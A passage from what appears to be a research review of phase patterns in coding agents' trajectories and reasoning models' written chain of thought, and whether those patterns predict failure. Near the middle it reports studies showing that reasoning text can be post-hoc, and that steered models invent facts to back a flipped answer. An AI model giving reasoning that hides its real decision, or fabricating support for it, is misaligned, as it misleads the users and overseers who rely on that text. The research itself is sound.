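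Mehtiyev and Assunção's rules match patterns in the text of commands and results. They failed on only 18 of the 9,374 trajectories, but that figure doesn't measure how often the labels are right. The best evidence on that comes from Sahoo and colleagues, whose system AgentLens sorts steps into exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). It applies seven rules in a fixed order. The first four depend only on the type of tool, so using a search tool always counts as exploration and editing source code always counts as implementation. The other three also use the history of the run. A command such as `grep` counts as exploration even after an edit, but a second look at a file the agent has changed counts as verification. When the researchers labelled terminal commands by tool alone, 70–80% of the steps fell into one category.

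The seven annotators who reached the kappa of 0.933 were five software engineers and two language models. At least two-thirds of them chose the same label for 192 of the 200 steps, and AgentLens matched 93.8% of those labels. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled 63 steps as verification, that the annotators agreed on 54 of these, and that it missed only one other step they called verification. AgentLens therefore seems to overcount verification slightly, although Sahoo and colleagues describe the opposite error as typical, in which AgentLens labels a reread after an edit as exploration and people label it as verification.

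These results are good for categories but less informative about blocks, because the annotators labelled separate steps and did not mark where phases begin and end. Wrong labels can also break up a sequence. At an error rate of 6%, a run of 40 steps has two or three wrong labels, and each one in the middle of a block splits it into three.

Even correct labels depend on how the phases are defined. At step 11 of the Django run, Devstral-Small looked again at a file it had edited. Liu and colleagues classify this as a return from patching to localization, which they call a backtrack. Under the AgentLens rule for edited files, it would be verification, and so a step forward.

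### The sequences that researchers found

In all eight of Liu and colleagues' combinations, most runs begin with localization. The average run has 8.39 blocks, and the longest has 188. A run that went through each phase once would have three, so agents usually return to earlier phases, as the developers in Alaboudi and LaToza's recordings did. A few very long runs may raise the average.

The scaffold affects the sequence of phases too. With the same model, SWE-agent usually leaves localization within one or two phase changes and settles into short cycles of patching and validation, while OpenHands tends to stay in localization longer.

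Liu and colleagues also looked for the longest patterns shared by at least 30% of the runs in a group. On easy tasks (less than 15 minutes for a person to fix), the most common pattern among resolved runs was a plain L, P, V in five of the eight combinations. The table gives the patterns for medium tasks (15 to 60 minutes). A subscript is the minimum length of a block, and a superscript is the number of repetitions.

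| Scaffold and model | Resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Devstral-Small | $L\,(PV)^2$ | $L_2\,(PV)^3$ |
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3 | $L\,P\,V$ | $L\,(PV)^2$ |
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek-R1 | $L\,P\,V$ | $L\,(PV)^2$ |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | $L_6\,P\,V\,L\,V$ | $L_7\,P\,V\,L\,V$ |
| OpenHands, Devstral-Small | $L_{10}\,P\,V\,L\,V$ | $L_8\,P\,V\,L\,V$ |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3 | $L_2\,P\,V$ | $L_2\,P\,V$ |
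| OpenHands, DeepSeek-R1 | $L\,P\,V$ | $(L_3 P)^2\,V$ |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | $L_3\,P\,(VL)^2$ | $L_5\,P\,V\,L\,V$ |

Liu and colleagues describe resolved runs as coherent and unresolved ones as repetitive or disordered. The table supports this for SWE-agent with the three weaker models, where the unresolved pattern has one more cycle of patching and validation. That difference is small, and it could arise because the unresolved tasks were harder. With OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3 has the same pattern in resolved and unresolved runs.

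Claude Sonnet 4's resolved and unresolved runs look much alike under both scaffolds. Liu and colleagues also compared resolved and unresolved runs on six measures of size and repetition, such as the number of distinct actions and how often the agent repeated one. Most of these measures differed significantly between the two groups for the other models, but not for Claude. Claude was the strongest model in the study, and today's models are much stronger, so phase sequences may be even less informative about failure in current agents.

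### Labels that build in the order

Graphectory classifies a test run as localization if it comes before the first edit and as validation if it comes after. Under these rules, validation can hardly ever come before patching, whatever the agent does.

Graphectory's history-dependent labels make exploration, change and verification more likely to appear in that order, even when an agent acts at random. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between reading source code, editing it and running tests. If the labels ignored history, the three kinds of action could first appear in any of six equally likely orders, so exploration, change and verification would appear in that order in one run out of six. Under Graphectory's rules, they appear in that order whenever the first action isn't an edit, which is two runs out of three. The finding that most runs start with localization therefore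 mainly means that most agents don't begin by editing source code.

A fairer test of order needs labels that don't depend on the first edit, so that the labelling can't produce the order itself. Bouzenia and Pradel used labels of this kind. They sorted actions into eight categories, such as exploring, reproducing the bug, writing a fix and running tests, and plotted how each category's share changed over a run. In OpenHands, exploring and searching made up about half of the actions in the first fifth of the run. In the last fifth, 75% of actions were writing fixes, reproducing the bug or running tests.

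The other two agents show less of it. RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, was already writing fixes and running tests for half of the first fifth of its runs, and for about 70% of the rest. AutoCodeRover moved from searching to fixing in a median of five steps, and ran no tests because its designers had left them out. The samples are small, at 40 runs per agent, and the systems are old. The figures are also averages across runs, so they would show the same gradual shift whether an agent switched sharply between phases in each run or slowly changed its mix of actions.

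Sahoo and colleagues tested whether good order goes with success. They call a move such as exploration to implementation forward and a move such as verification to exploration a backtrack. If a run has *f* forward moves, *b* backtracks and *r* blind retries (near-identical repeats of a failed action) among *T* transitions, its coherence is approximately

$$\frac{f}{f+b}\left(1-\frac{r}{T}\right)$$

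A run that explores twice, implements and verifies scores 1. A run with six forward moves, two backtracks, four transitions within a phase and four blind retries scores $\frac{6}{8}\left(1-\frac{4}{12}\right) = 0.5$. On 1,815 runs by eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, this score separated passing from failing runs with an AUROC of 0.728, so orderly runs pass more often. However, the score counts every backtrack as a fault, so it would have penalised Schoenfeld's students for the restart that led them to a solution.

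### Instructions that prescribe the order

Agents may also explore, edit and verify in that order because they are prompted to. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared Claude Sonnet 4 under SWE-agent's 350-character prompt and OpenHands' 5,602-character prompt. The model did nearly the same amount of validation with both, averaging 18.2 actions per run with the short prompt and 20.0 with the long one. It wrote more reproduction scripts under SWE-agent and searched more under OpenHands.

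The comparison shows that a strong model doesn't need detailed instructions to verify its work. But both prompts prescribe much the same order of steps, so we can't tell from it what the model would do with no instructions at all.

Liu and colleagues' study also suggests that prompts have limited control over what agents do. All four models received the same instructions under SWE-agent, but Claude Sonnet 4 typically went back to reading code after a test and then tested again, while DeepSeek-V3 sometimes submitted without testing.

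Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built their own scaffold and switched its planning component on and off. With planning on, the model must write a plan before it acts and can update the plan as it works. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and Mistral Medium 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified and on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Planning kept the weaker models' runs going long enough for the agent to attempt an edit. For the stronger models, it mainly removed redundant checks after the edit, which made runs cheaper and hardly changed their accuracy.

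So the stronger models checked their edits more when they weren't told to plan. This is also some of the best evidence that verification has a distinct function, since a single change in the instructions shortened mainly that part of the run. The rest of the scaffold's prompt stayed in place, though, so the models still had other instructions.

### Inferring phases from the data

Researchers can avoid choosing the phases in advance by fitting a model with hidden states, but they still have to choose how many states to use and what to call them. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments*, a 2026 tutorial on the records that people leave when they take tests on a computer, explains the usual procedure. The analyst fits hidden Markov models with different numbers of states and compares them on criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra states, and also considers which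 model is easiest to interpret. The states are only numbered, so the analyst names each one by looking at the actions it tends to produce.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses a related method that learns a state machine, a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them. A machine with 10 states describes 500 runs of one coding agent, and one with 25 states describes 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, so the agents' behaviour is regular enough to summarise briefly. But the smaller machine mainly shows a cycle in which the agent runs a command, reads the output, edits and reads the output again. This resembles the edit-and-test cycles of human developers more than a series of phases. The researchers grouped SWE-agent's 175 commands into seven categories before learning the larger machine, so its states partly reflect their judgement.

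Hidden phases should also be detectable in the statistics of a run. If an agent stays in an exploring state for many steps, its earlier actions should help predict its next one, even when its current action is known. *Taxi* (2026) reports such a measurement for four agents, based on Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude and DeepSeek, that judged whether flagged code was really vulnerable. With 29 categories of behaviour, the uncertainty about the next step was about 4.2 bits, equivalent to 18 equally likely options. Knowing the current behaviour reduced it to 3.3 bits, or about 10 options. Knowing the previous behaviour as well reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits.

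Almost all the useful information was in the current action, which is evidence against long-lasting hidden phases in these runs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the measurement included only one earlier step, and an agent's position in the run might have been more informative. Agents also have fewer reasons to change activity when judging flagged code than when repairing a bug.

Analysts can also infer hidden states from the model's internal activity. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a method that learned states, without phase labels, from the activity of GPT-OSS-20B as it solved mathematics problems. These states were stable and had recognisable meanings, but applying the same grouping procedure to the raw activity produced states that switched frequently. The way analysts process the data can therefore affect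 whether hidden phases appear contiguous.

### Agents that do other work

Much of the evidence above comes from bug repair, where an edit clearly separates searching for the fault from checking the fix. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the scaffold of that name, reported recurring sequences of actions for reproducing a bug, finding the code, and proposing and checking edits. The phases are less orderly when agents build a program from scratch. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents write whole software projects, strong models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 cycle between editing and testing. Weaker models often alternate between listing directories and reading files without editing, or make several edits in a row without testing.

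Agents that search the web have no equivalent of a coding agent's edit. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines a search agent by three actions: searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. An agent searches and fetches both when it looks for a candidate answer and when it checks one against a second source. A researcher therefore has to read the queries or the reasoning to find a verification phase.

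*Explore Before Committing* (2026) divides the work of research agents into choosing a direction (exploration), collecting evidence with tools, and writing an answer (synthesis). It assigns each failed run to the earliest stage at which an error became unrecoverable. About 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, began in exploration. The figure was only about 6% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, where more failures began in synthesis. The stages are useful for describing failures, but which stage matters most depends on the task.

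For web navigation, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses the categories Inspect, Navigate and Commit. Commit refers to a kind of action, which is narrower than settling on a plan. Inspect covers both exploration and verification, since an agent may inspect a page to learn what is on it or to confirm that an earlier click worked.

For agents that operate desktop software, *Gym-Anything* (2026) lets a language model divide each run into whatever phases seem natural. Among 2,981 runs, of which 701 passed, the recurring patterns included exploring the interface, retrying and checking the result. Some patterns, such as blocked access, had no counterpart in the three-phase scheme. Blocked access, which includes failed logins, took up 23% of the steps in failed runs and 4% in successful ones. An agent that can't log in may look as if it is thrashing, but a firmer plan wouldn't help. This approach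 finds phases that the researchers didn't expect, but a model that has to divide a run into phases will do so even if the boundaries are arbitrary.

Reverse engineering, in which an agent works out what a program does without its source code, has a clearer sequence of activities. *Reveree* (2026) sorts actions into first inspection, reading the code, running the program, writing a script to solve the puzzle, submitting the solution (validation), and everything else. The researchers developed 20 detailed codes from a pilot sample, then grouped them into these categories. Because validation covers only submissions, an agent that tests its script without submitting a solution is still counted as scripting.

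Agents in most of these fields gather information before they act on it, so some form of exploration is common well outside coding. A separate verification phase is harder to find outside coding. It is clearest when the agent has a tool for checking, such as a test suite, that differs from its tools for exploring.

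## Phases inside a model's written reasoning

Liu and colleagues left reasoning out of their phase labels, so their sequences can't show when an agent settled on an explanation. The reasoning might show this, and recent models write a great deal of it. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through training that rewards correct answers, to write at length about a problem before it answers. Much of the research uses DeepSeek-R1, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes as the first highly capable model to give users access to this text.

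Most of these studies give models mathematics problems and no tools, so the model gets no outside results while it works. The whole attempt corresponds to the reasoning within one step of an agent's trajectory.

### Coding sentences the way Schoenfeld coded speech

In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Schoenfeld's six activities to DeepSeek-R1's text and added a seventh, monitoring, for brief remarks about the work. "Next, we will differentiate both sides of the equation" counts as planning, "Maybe we can try substituting different values" as exploration, and "Wait" on its own as monitoring. People labelled 3,087 sentences from R1's answers to 38 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They also labelled each of the 915 paragraphs as main attempt, exploration or verification, because a model may plan or calculate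 while checking an answer.

The most common moves between different sentence labels were from reading to analysis, from planning to implementation and from exploration to analysis. Li, Zhang and colleagues think this pattern aligns strongly with human behaviour, though they didn't compare the text with recordings of people. As with Graphectory's labels, the expected order is partly built into their paragraph labels, because the guide tells annotators that paragraphs after the initial attempt should be exploration or verification.

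Three months later, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) published a larger study, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*. They used GPT-5, in a system named ThinkARM, to label 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote about 100 olympiad-level problems. They dropped the paragraph labels and added an eighth sentence label for stating the answer. On 7,067 sentences that people had also labelled, the agreement between GPT-5's labels and the human labels had a kappa of 0.83.

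That is high, but many of the errors fall between analysis and implementation. People labelled 1,407 of those sentences as analysis, and GPT-5 labelled 225 of these as implementation. The automatic labels are least reliable where commitment should appear, at the point where a model stops working out an approach and starts carrying it out. The planning label doesn't solve this, because ThinkARM's guide defines planning as "a commitment to a particular course of action", and that action can be a single line of algebra.

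The guide also lists typical phrases for each label, such as "Maybe we can try" for exploration. Li, Fan and colleagues later point out that exploratory sentences contain words like "maybe" and "suspect", and take this as a sign that the labels capture real differences. This reasoning is partly circular, because the guide already lists such phrases as typical of exploration.

### How the activities are spread over a text

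ThinkARM divides each text into 25 equal parts. In the reasoning models, reading, analysis, planning and exploration are most common early, implementation peaks in the middle, and verification increases towards the end. This pattern is better evidence that the activities come in the expected order than Graphectory's results are, because ThinkARM's labels depend much less on position.

The curves are weaker evidence for separate phases. They are averages over many texts, and Li, Fan and colleagues scaled each curve separately, so they show when verification happens but not how much of the text it takes up. The patterns that best distinguish reasoning from a model's final answer are short alternations, such as exploration followed by monitoring, or verification followed by more exploration. These alternations look more like programmers' edit-and-test cycles than like long blocks of a single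 activity.

The table shows how some of the models divided their text, in percent of tokens. It leaves out reading, planning, monitoring and stating the answer.

| Model | Tokens per answer | Analysis | Implementation | Exploration | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9,250 | 30.8 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 12,931 | 25.6 | 36.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 2,649 | 13.0 | 65.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
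| GPT-4o | 690 | 22.7 | 40.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| o3-mini, final answer only | 1,027 | 31.9 | 35.3 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

The two rows for Qwen3-32B are the fairest comparison because the model is the same. With reasoning on, it explores and verifies far more and spends a smaller share of its text on calculation. The last row covers OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model whose reasoning is hidden. ThinkARM could label only its final answer, which contains almost no exploration. A reader who sees only a model's final answer could wrongly conclude that the model never explored.

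A similar mix of activities doesn't imply similar ability. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Exploration makes up 13.2% of the smaller model's text and verification 11.4%, but it may have picked up DeepSeek-R1's style without the same skill.

On 50 easier, grade-school problems, verification made up 55.9% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1's share stayed low at 8.2%. Qwen3's share was largest on these problems, even though they needed checking least. Verification can therefore expand separately from the other activities, which is one sign that it has a distinct function.

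### Moves that go with correct answers

Li, Fan and colleagues also tested which features of the texts correlate with correct answers, using 500 texts from five open reasoning models. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a correct answer from a weighted sum of features. The features included each activity's share of the text and the number of moves between each pair of activities. They standardised the features, so raising one by a standard deviation multiplies the estimated odds by $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is that feature's weight.

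Moves from exploration to monitoring had the largest positive weight, 0.41, which raises the odds of a correct answer by about half. Moves from exploration to analysis were also associated with correct answers. The share of exploration had a weight of −0.54, which cuts the odds of a correct answer by about 40%. Moves from exploration straight to verification or to a final answer were also associated with wrong answers.

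This resembles Schoenfeld's finding that good solvers stop to ask whether an idea is worth pursuing. However, the regression doesn't account for how hard each problem was. Hard problems probably cause both more exploration and more wrong answers, so we can't conclude that exploring less would help. A move to monitoring can also be just the word "Wait".

### A first pass, then reconsideration

Marjanović and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in larger units. They had GPT-4o label 400 texts and checked its work. R1 first restates the problem. It then breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer, a phase they call the bloom cycle. Next, it reconsiders that answer, often several times, in reconstruction cycles before giving a short final decision.

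Marjanović and colleagues give the example of a question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. R1 calculates the total, 3, in its first pass. It then checks three times whether "half that much" might mean something else, and gets 3 each time. They call this rumination.

Reconsideration can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Asked how many ways 8 people can sit around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together, R1 first treats the three as a block and gets the correct answer:

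$$5! \times 3! = 720$$

R1 then fixes Pierre's seat and puts the other two on either side of him, which gives 240. This count leaves out the seatings with Pierre at one end of the trio. R1 is still comparing the two methods in the thirteenth cycle, and in the twentieth it gets 480. The same behavior in a coding agent would look like thrashing.

R1's restatement of the problem and its final decision stayed about the same length across four kinds of task, from mathematics to harmful requests. The tasks differed mainly in how much R1 reconsidered. This is good evidence that reconsideration is a separate part of the process, although it happens in repeated rounds rather than in one verification phase at the end.

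It also suggests that ThinkARM's figure of about 10% for verification is too low. When a model recalculates an answer to check it, ThinkARM labels most of those sentences as analysis or implementation. By the measure of Marjanović and colleagues, reconstruction cycles made up most of the text from a newer model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. Both measurements can be right, because ThinkARM classifies what each sentence does rather than why the model is doing it. The same ambiguity arises when an agent rereads a file after editing it.

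OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote much shorter texts without the repeated reconsideration. All three models still did best at an intermediate length, and their correct texts were shorter on average than their incorrect ones. Long deliberation is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong, but as with exploration, harder problems may cause both the length and the errors.

### Dropping a promising line too soon

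*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "underthinking" for when a model abandons a promising line of reasoning before following it far enough. This is the closest match in this research to the claim that commitment is missing. On a difficult mathematics contest, wrong answers from models such as QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 contained about five times as many changes of approach and over three times as many tokens as their correct answers.

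A model might also switch often because it has no good ideas. To separate the two cases, Wang and colleagues asked two other models whether each abandoned line could have led to the right answer. Their underthinking score for a single wrong answer is

$$1 - \frac{p}{t}$$

where *t* is the length of the answer in tokens and *p* is the length up to the end of the first promising line. If there was no promising line, *p* equals *t* and the answer scores 0. A model's score on a test is the average over its wrong answers. In one case QwQ found a workable approach within 411 tokens, then wrote about 7,270 more and guessed. That answer scores about 0.95.

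The judging models found a promising line of reasoning in more than 70% of the wrong answers, but I would put little weight on that figure as evidence that the wrong answers came from failing to commit to a promising line. These models had been told the correct answer, and in a test they accepted about 18% of wrong lines. If those errors were independent, an answer with ten wrong lines would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that they judged promising.

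A better test is to make the models switch lines of reasoning less often. Wang and colleagues tried this by subtracting 3 from the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each new line, before the model converted scores into probabilities. This makes those words about 20 times less likely relative to other words.

| Model and test | Switching words per answer | Accuracy |
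|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH500 (hardest) | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |

Accuracy rose every time, so some of the switching was harmful. But the largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching, and DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point when it switched less than half as often. If it had been getting answers wrong mainly because it failed to commit, it should have gained much more.

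Later work sometimes uses "underthinking" differently. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) measures it by accuracy on a separate set of problems, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 32.1% without extended reasoning. A low score can mean that a model reasoned too little, whether or not it dropped a good idea.

### Whether the text shows the computation

So far, these studies assume that the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. A model might instead have its answer before it writes the reasoning, in which case the phases would describe a style of presentation.

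Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in a model's internal activity just before it began to reason. They used yes-or-no questions and five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are not reasoning models. For each model they took the average activity before "yes" answers and subtracted the average before "no" answers:

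$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the activity on a new question points in the direction $\mathbf{w}$, the more likely the answer is "yes". This measure predicted the answers almost perfectly on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, with AUROCs of 0.99 or more. Answers were harder to predict in advance on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.88.

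When the researchers added $\mathbf{w}$ to a model's activity as it wrote, the answer often flipped, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But a predictable answer isn't necessarily settled. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading version, all five models changed their answers more than half the time. In the one reasoning model they tried, they had some success predicting the answer but little success flipping it.

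Larger reasoning models show a similar split between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from the models' internal activity long before a monitor could tell it from the text. Stopping once the answer was readable saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy, compared with 30% on difficult science questions. Backtracking and sudden insights occurred almost only in texts where the signal read from the models' internal activity also shifted a lot. Written reconsideration can therefore reflect a real internal change, though not every "Wait" necessarily does.

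*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tries to locate the moment of commitment. The method cuts a text off after a given sentence and makes the model answer immediately. Past a point that varies between texts, further reasoning no longer affects the answer, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity can detect that point. Stopping there preserved accuracy better than stopping every text at the same percentage of its length. This method is the closest this literature comes to measuring commitment, and it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the text. But commitment here means only that the answer has stopped changing, and the answer may be wrong.

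The process may be gradual. In *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses an artificial search task, a classifier predicted whether the model's final answer would be correct. Its predictions were better than chance early in the reasoning and generally improved as the model went on.

### The car-wash question

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a small study, claims that a model can commit to a wrong answer and then disregard the fact that refutes it as it reasons. Jo tested Qwen3-8B on a single question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs with five prompts, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6. Written reasoning hardly helped, though 9 of the 10 correct answers came from runs that used it.

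An earlier version of the experiment seemed to show that reasoning helped more. Jo found that many of those runs had hit a length limit before giving an answer, and the effect disappeared with a higher limit. The same mistake is easy to make with agents that run out of steps.

Jo used a second language model to answer questions about the first model's internal activity. Just before the recommendation appeared, the second model answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. The result depended heavily on the question it was asked. It was right in 11 of 16 runs when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 when asked openly what the answer would be, even though the recommendation had already appeared.

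This evidence doesn't fully support the title. At the start of the reply, the reading was "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended that way, and the rise from there to the recommendation could be chance. Of the six runs examined that ended with "drive", five still read as "walk" just beforehand. So the model seems to lean towards walking before it answers, but it can still recommend driving. The internal evidence comes from 22 runs of one open-weight model on one question, so it gives little indication of how common such commitments are.

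### What the text can show about an agent

An agent's written reasoning is most useful for identifying which explanation the agent is working on. If the agent names a cause before it edits a file, it has at least considered that cause by then, which a list of commands wouldn't show. A researcher can then check whether the agent's next actions test the explanation or simply build on it, and whether the agent revises it after a failed test. The text is a less reliable record of when the agent made up its mind, particularly on easy tasks, where the agent may have settled on an answer long before it writes the answer down.

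Expressed doubt or confidence is a poor sign of whether an agent has committed to an answer. DeepSeek-R1 writes that it is confident and then reopens the question, and a model may keep writing "maybe" after its answer has stopped changing. An agent's actions after expressing doubt are better evidence.

Checking in a mathematics text also differs from verification by an agent. R1 can only reread and recalculate, so it may repeat the same mistake, whereas a coding agent can run a test and get a result it didn't expect. Switching approaches is also more disruptive for agents. A model that abandons a line of algebra loses some tokens, but an agent that abandons a repair may leave half-finished changes in the code.

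Few studies have looked at internal commitment in models that act. Jo describes a 2026 study in which Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted from a model's internal activity, before it had written anything, whether it would call a tool, and could reverse the decision by altering that activity. That study concerns a single action. Researchers so far have to judge mainly from an agent's behavior whether it holds on to one explanation over fifty steps, with new results arriving after each.

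## What it takes to call a pattern characteristic of failure

Failed trajectories often contain loops, repeated edits and abandoned plans, but this doesn't show that the agents failed because of them. Successful runs may contain just as many, or a hard task may produce both the loops and the failure. To count as a characteristic failure mode, a pattern should pass four tests:

1. It is common among failed runs.
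2. It is rarer among successful runs.
3. The difference remains when the failed and successful runs were at equally difficult tasks.
4. It causes failure, so agents succeed more often when someone removes it.

The missing-commitment claim has to pass all of these tests. It is about typical failures, so most failures should show the pattern. It is also causal, so only an experiment that changes the course of a run can establish it.

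### How common a pattern is

Some patterns are more common in failures than in successes but still don't occur in most failures. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) studied three coding agents, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, with models from 2024 and 2025. They checked whether each agent had edited every file in the reference patch, which is the human developers' fix for the bug. On SWE-bench Verified, 33–41% of failed runs missed at least one of these files, compared with 4–8% of successful runs. Most failed runs therefore edited all the right files and went wrong in some other way.

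Other patterns are common in successes too. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), which studies agents that operate software through its graphical interface, 51% of 1,294 successful runs contained a loop or a departure from the expected path. Loops alone appeared in 21% of successful runs with detailed instructions and 27% of those with concise ones. Failed runs were less stable on average, so instability may still pass the second test, but an agent that loops can still succeed.

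How well a pattern predicts failure also depends on the agent's success rate. Suppose that loops appear in 60% of an agent's failures and 20% of its successes. If the agent solves 80 tasks out of 100, it loops in 12 failed runs and 16 successful ones, so most of the runs with loops succeed. If it solves only 20, it loops in 48 failed runs and 4 successful ones. Someone who studied only the weaker agent might conclude that looping nearly always leads to failure, although both agents have the same loop rates in failures and successes.

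### Longer runs and harder tasks

An agent that never commits is likely to keep working for a long time, so failed runs should be longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that they are. Their average step counts on SWE-bench Verified are high because they counted each thought, action and result as a separate step.

| Agent and model | Successful runs | Failed runs | Difference |
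|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet (2024) | 54.1 | 98.6 | +82.5% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 152.0 | 180.1 | +18.5% |
| Prometheus, Devstral Medium | 146.6 | 220.9 | +50.7% |

On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, failed runs were between 12.6% and 56.6% longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that stopping long runs early could save computation on attempts that would fail anyway. However, they didn't check whether the failed runs were longer because the tasks were harder.

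Mehtiyev and Assunção designed their study to check this. They took the trajectories from public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, in which each of the 19 agents attempted all or nearly all of the tasks once. The results form a grid with a row for each agent and a column for each task, which allows two comparisons.

When each agent's runs were compared across tasks, failed runs were longer than resolved ones for all 19 agents, by 14.0% for OpenHands with GPT-5 and by up to 111.9% for SWE-agent with a 32-billion-parameter model. Converted to AUROC, the effects range from 0.59 to 0.78, so length separates an agent's failures from its successes moderately well. This confirms the earlier finding, but not independently, because both studies took runs from the benchmark's public archive.

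Each column compares different agents on the same task. Resolved and failed runs can be compared this way only on the 416 contested tasks, which some agents solved and others didn't. The other tasks were solved by either no agent (55) or every agent (29). On the contested tasks, the result reversed, with resolved runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The resolved runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

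An invented example shows how both results can be true. A strong agent and a weak agent attempt three tasks of increasing difficulty.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | Solved in 30 steps | Solved in 40 steps | Failed after 60 steps |
| Weak agent | Solved in 10 steps | Failed after 20 steps | Failed after 40 steps |

The strong agent's successes average 35 steps and its failure took 60. The weak agent's success took 10 steps and its failures average 30. Each agent's failures are therefore longer on average than its successes. But on task 2, the only contested task, the success took 40 steps and the failure took 20.

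In this example, the length of a run depends only on the agent and the task, not on whether the run succeeded. The weak agent always takes 20 fewer steps than the strong one, and both agents take 10 more steps on task 2 than on task 1 and another 20 on task 3. Failures look long along the rows because agents fail on hard tasks, and short down the column because weak agents do less work.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's data fit the first half of this explanation well. All 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, with rank correlations between solve rate and number of steps ranging from −0.13 to −0.57. The second half is also plausible, because the stronger agents tended to read more before their first edit and to spend more of the run on checking.

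The reversal therefore shows that task difficulty and agent strength affect run length enough to change the direction of the result, not that taking more steps helps. Claims that failed runs loop more, edit more or explore longer need the same scrutiny, because looping, editing and exploration all tend to increase with run length.

### The same signal in 126 agents

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signs of failure found in one agent also apply to others. The study analysed 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified by 126 configurations, each a pairing of a model with one of 43 scaffolds. Within each configuration, it compared resolved and failed runs on 13 measures of behaviour. For each measure, the table gives the number of configurations in which lower values were associated with success and the number in which higher values were. It covers the 119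 configurations with enough resolved and failed runs to compare. Configurations not counted in a row showed no difference on that measure.

| Measure | Lower value goes with success | Higher value goes with success |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that produce an error | 47 | 48 |
| Share of actions that run tests | 29 | 55 |
| Share of actions that explore | 61 | 44 |
| Number of steps | 111 | 4 |
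| Revisit rate | 113 | 3 |
| Backtrack rate | 102 | 8 |

The even split on errors is probably not just chance, since Ma and colleagues estimate that sampling noise explains only about 31% of the variation between configurations on this measure. They suggest that errors are a normal part of repair when an agent edits and tests in short cycles, whereas in a long exploratory run they may mean that the agent is stuck. They didn't test this explanation, but the split shows that a high error rate isn't a general sign of failure. Quick recovery isn't a general sign of success either, since agents that recovered from their first series of errors within two steps succeeded more often in 44 configurations and less often in 54.

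The results for revisits and backtracking are much more consistent. At least 88% of the configurations that showed any difference agreed on its direction for these measures, for the number of steps and for two measures of how varied the sequence of actions was. Because of how the measures are defined, this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears that failing agents repeat themselves without making progress.

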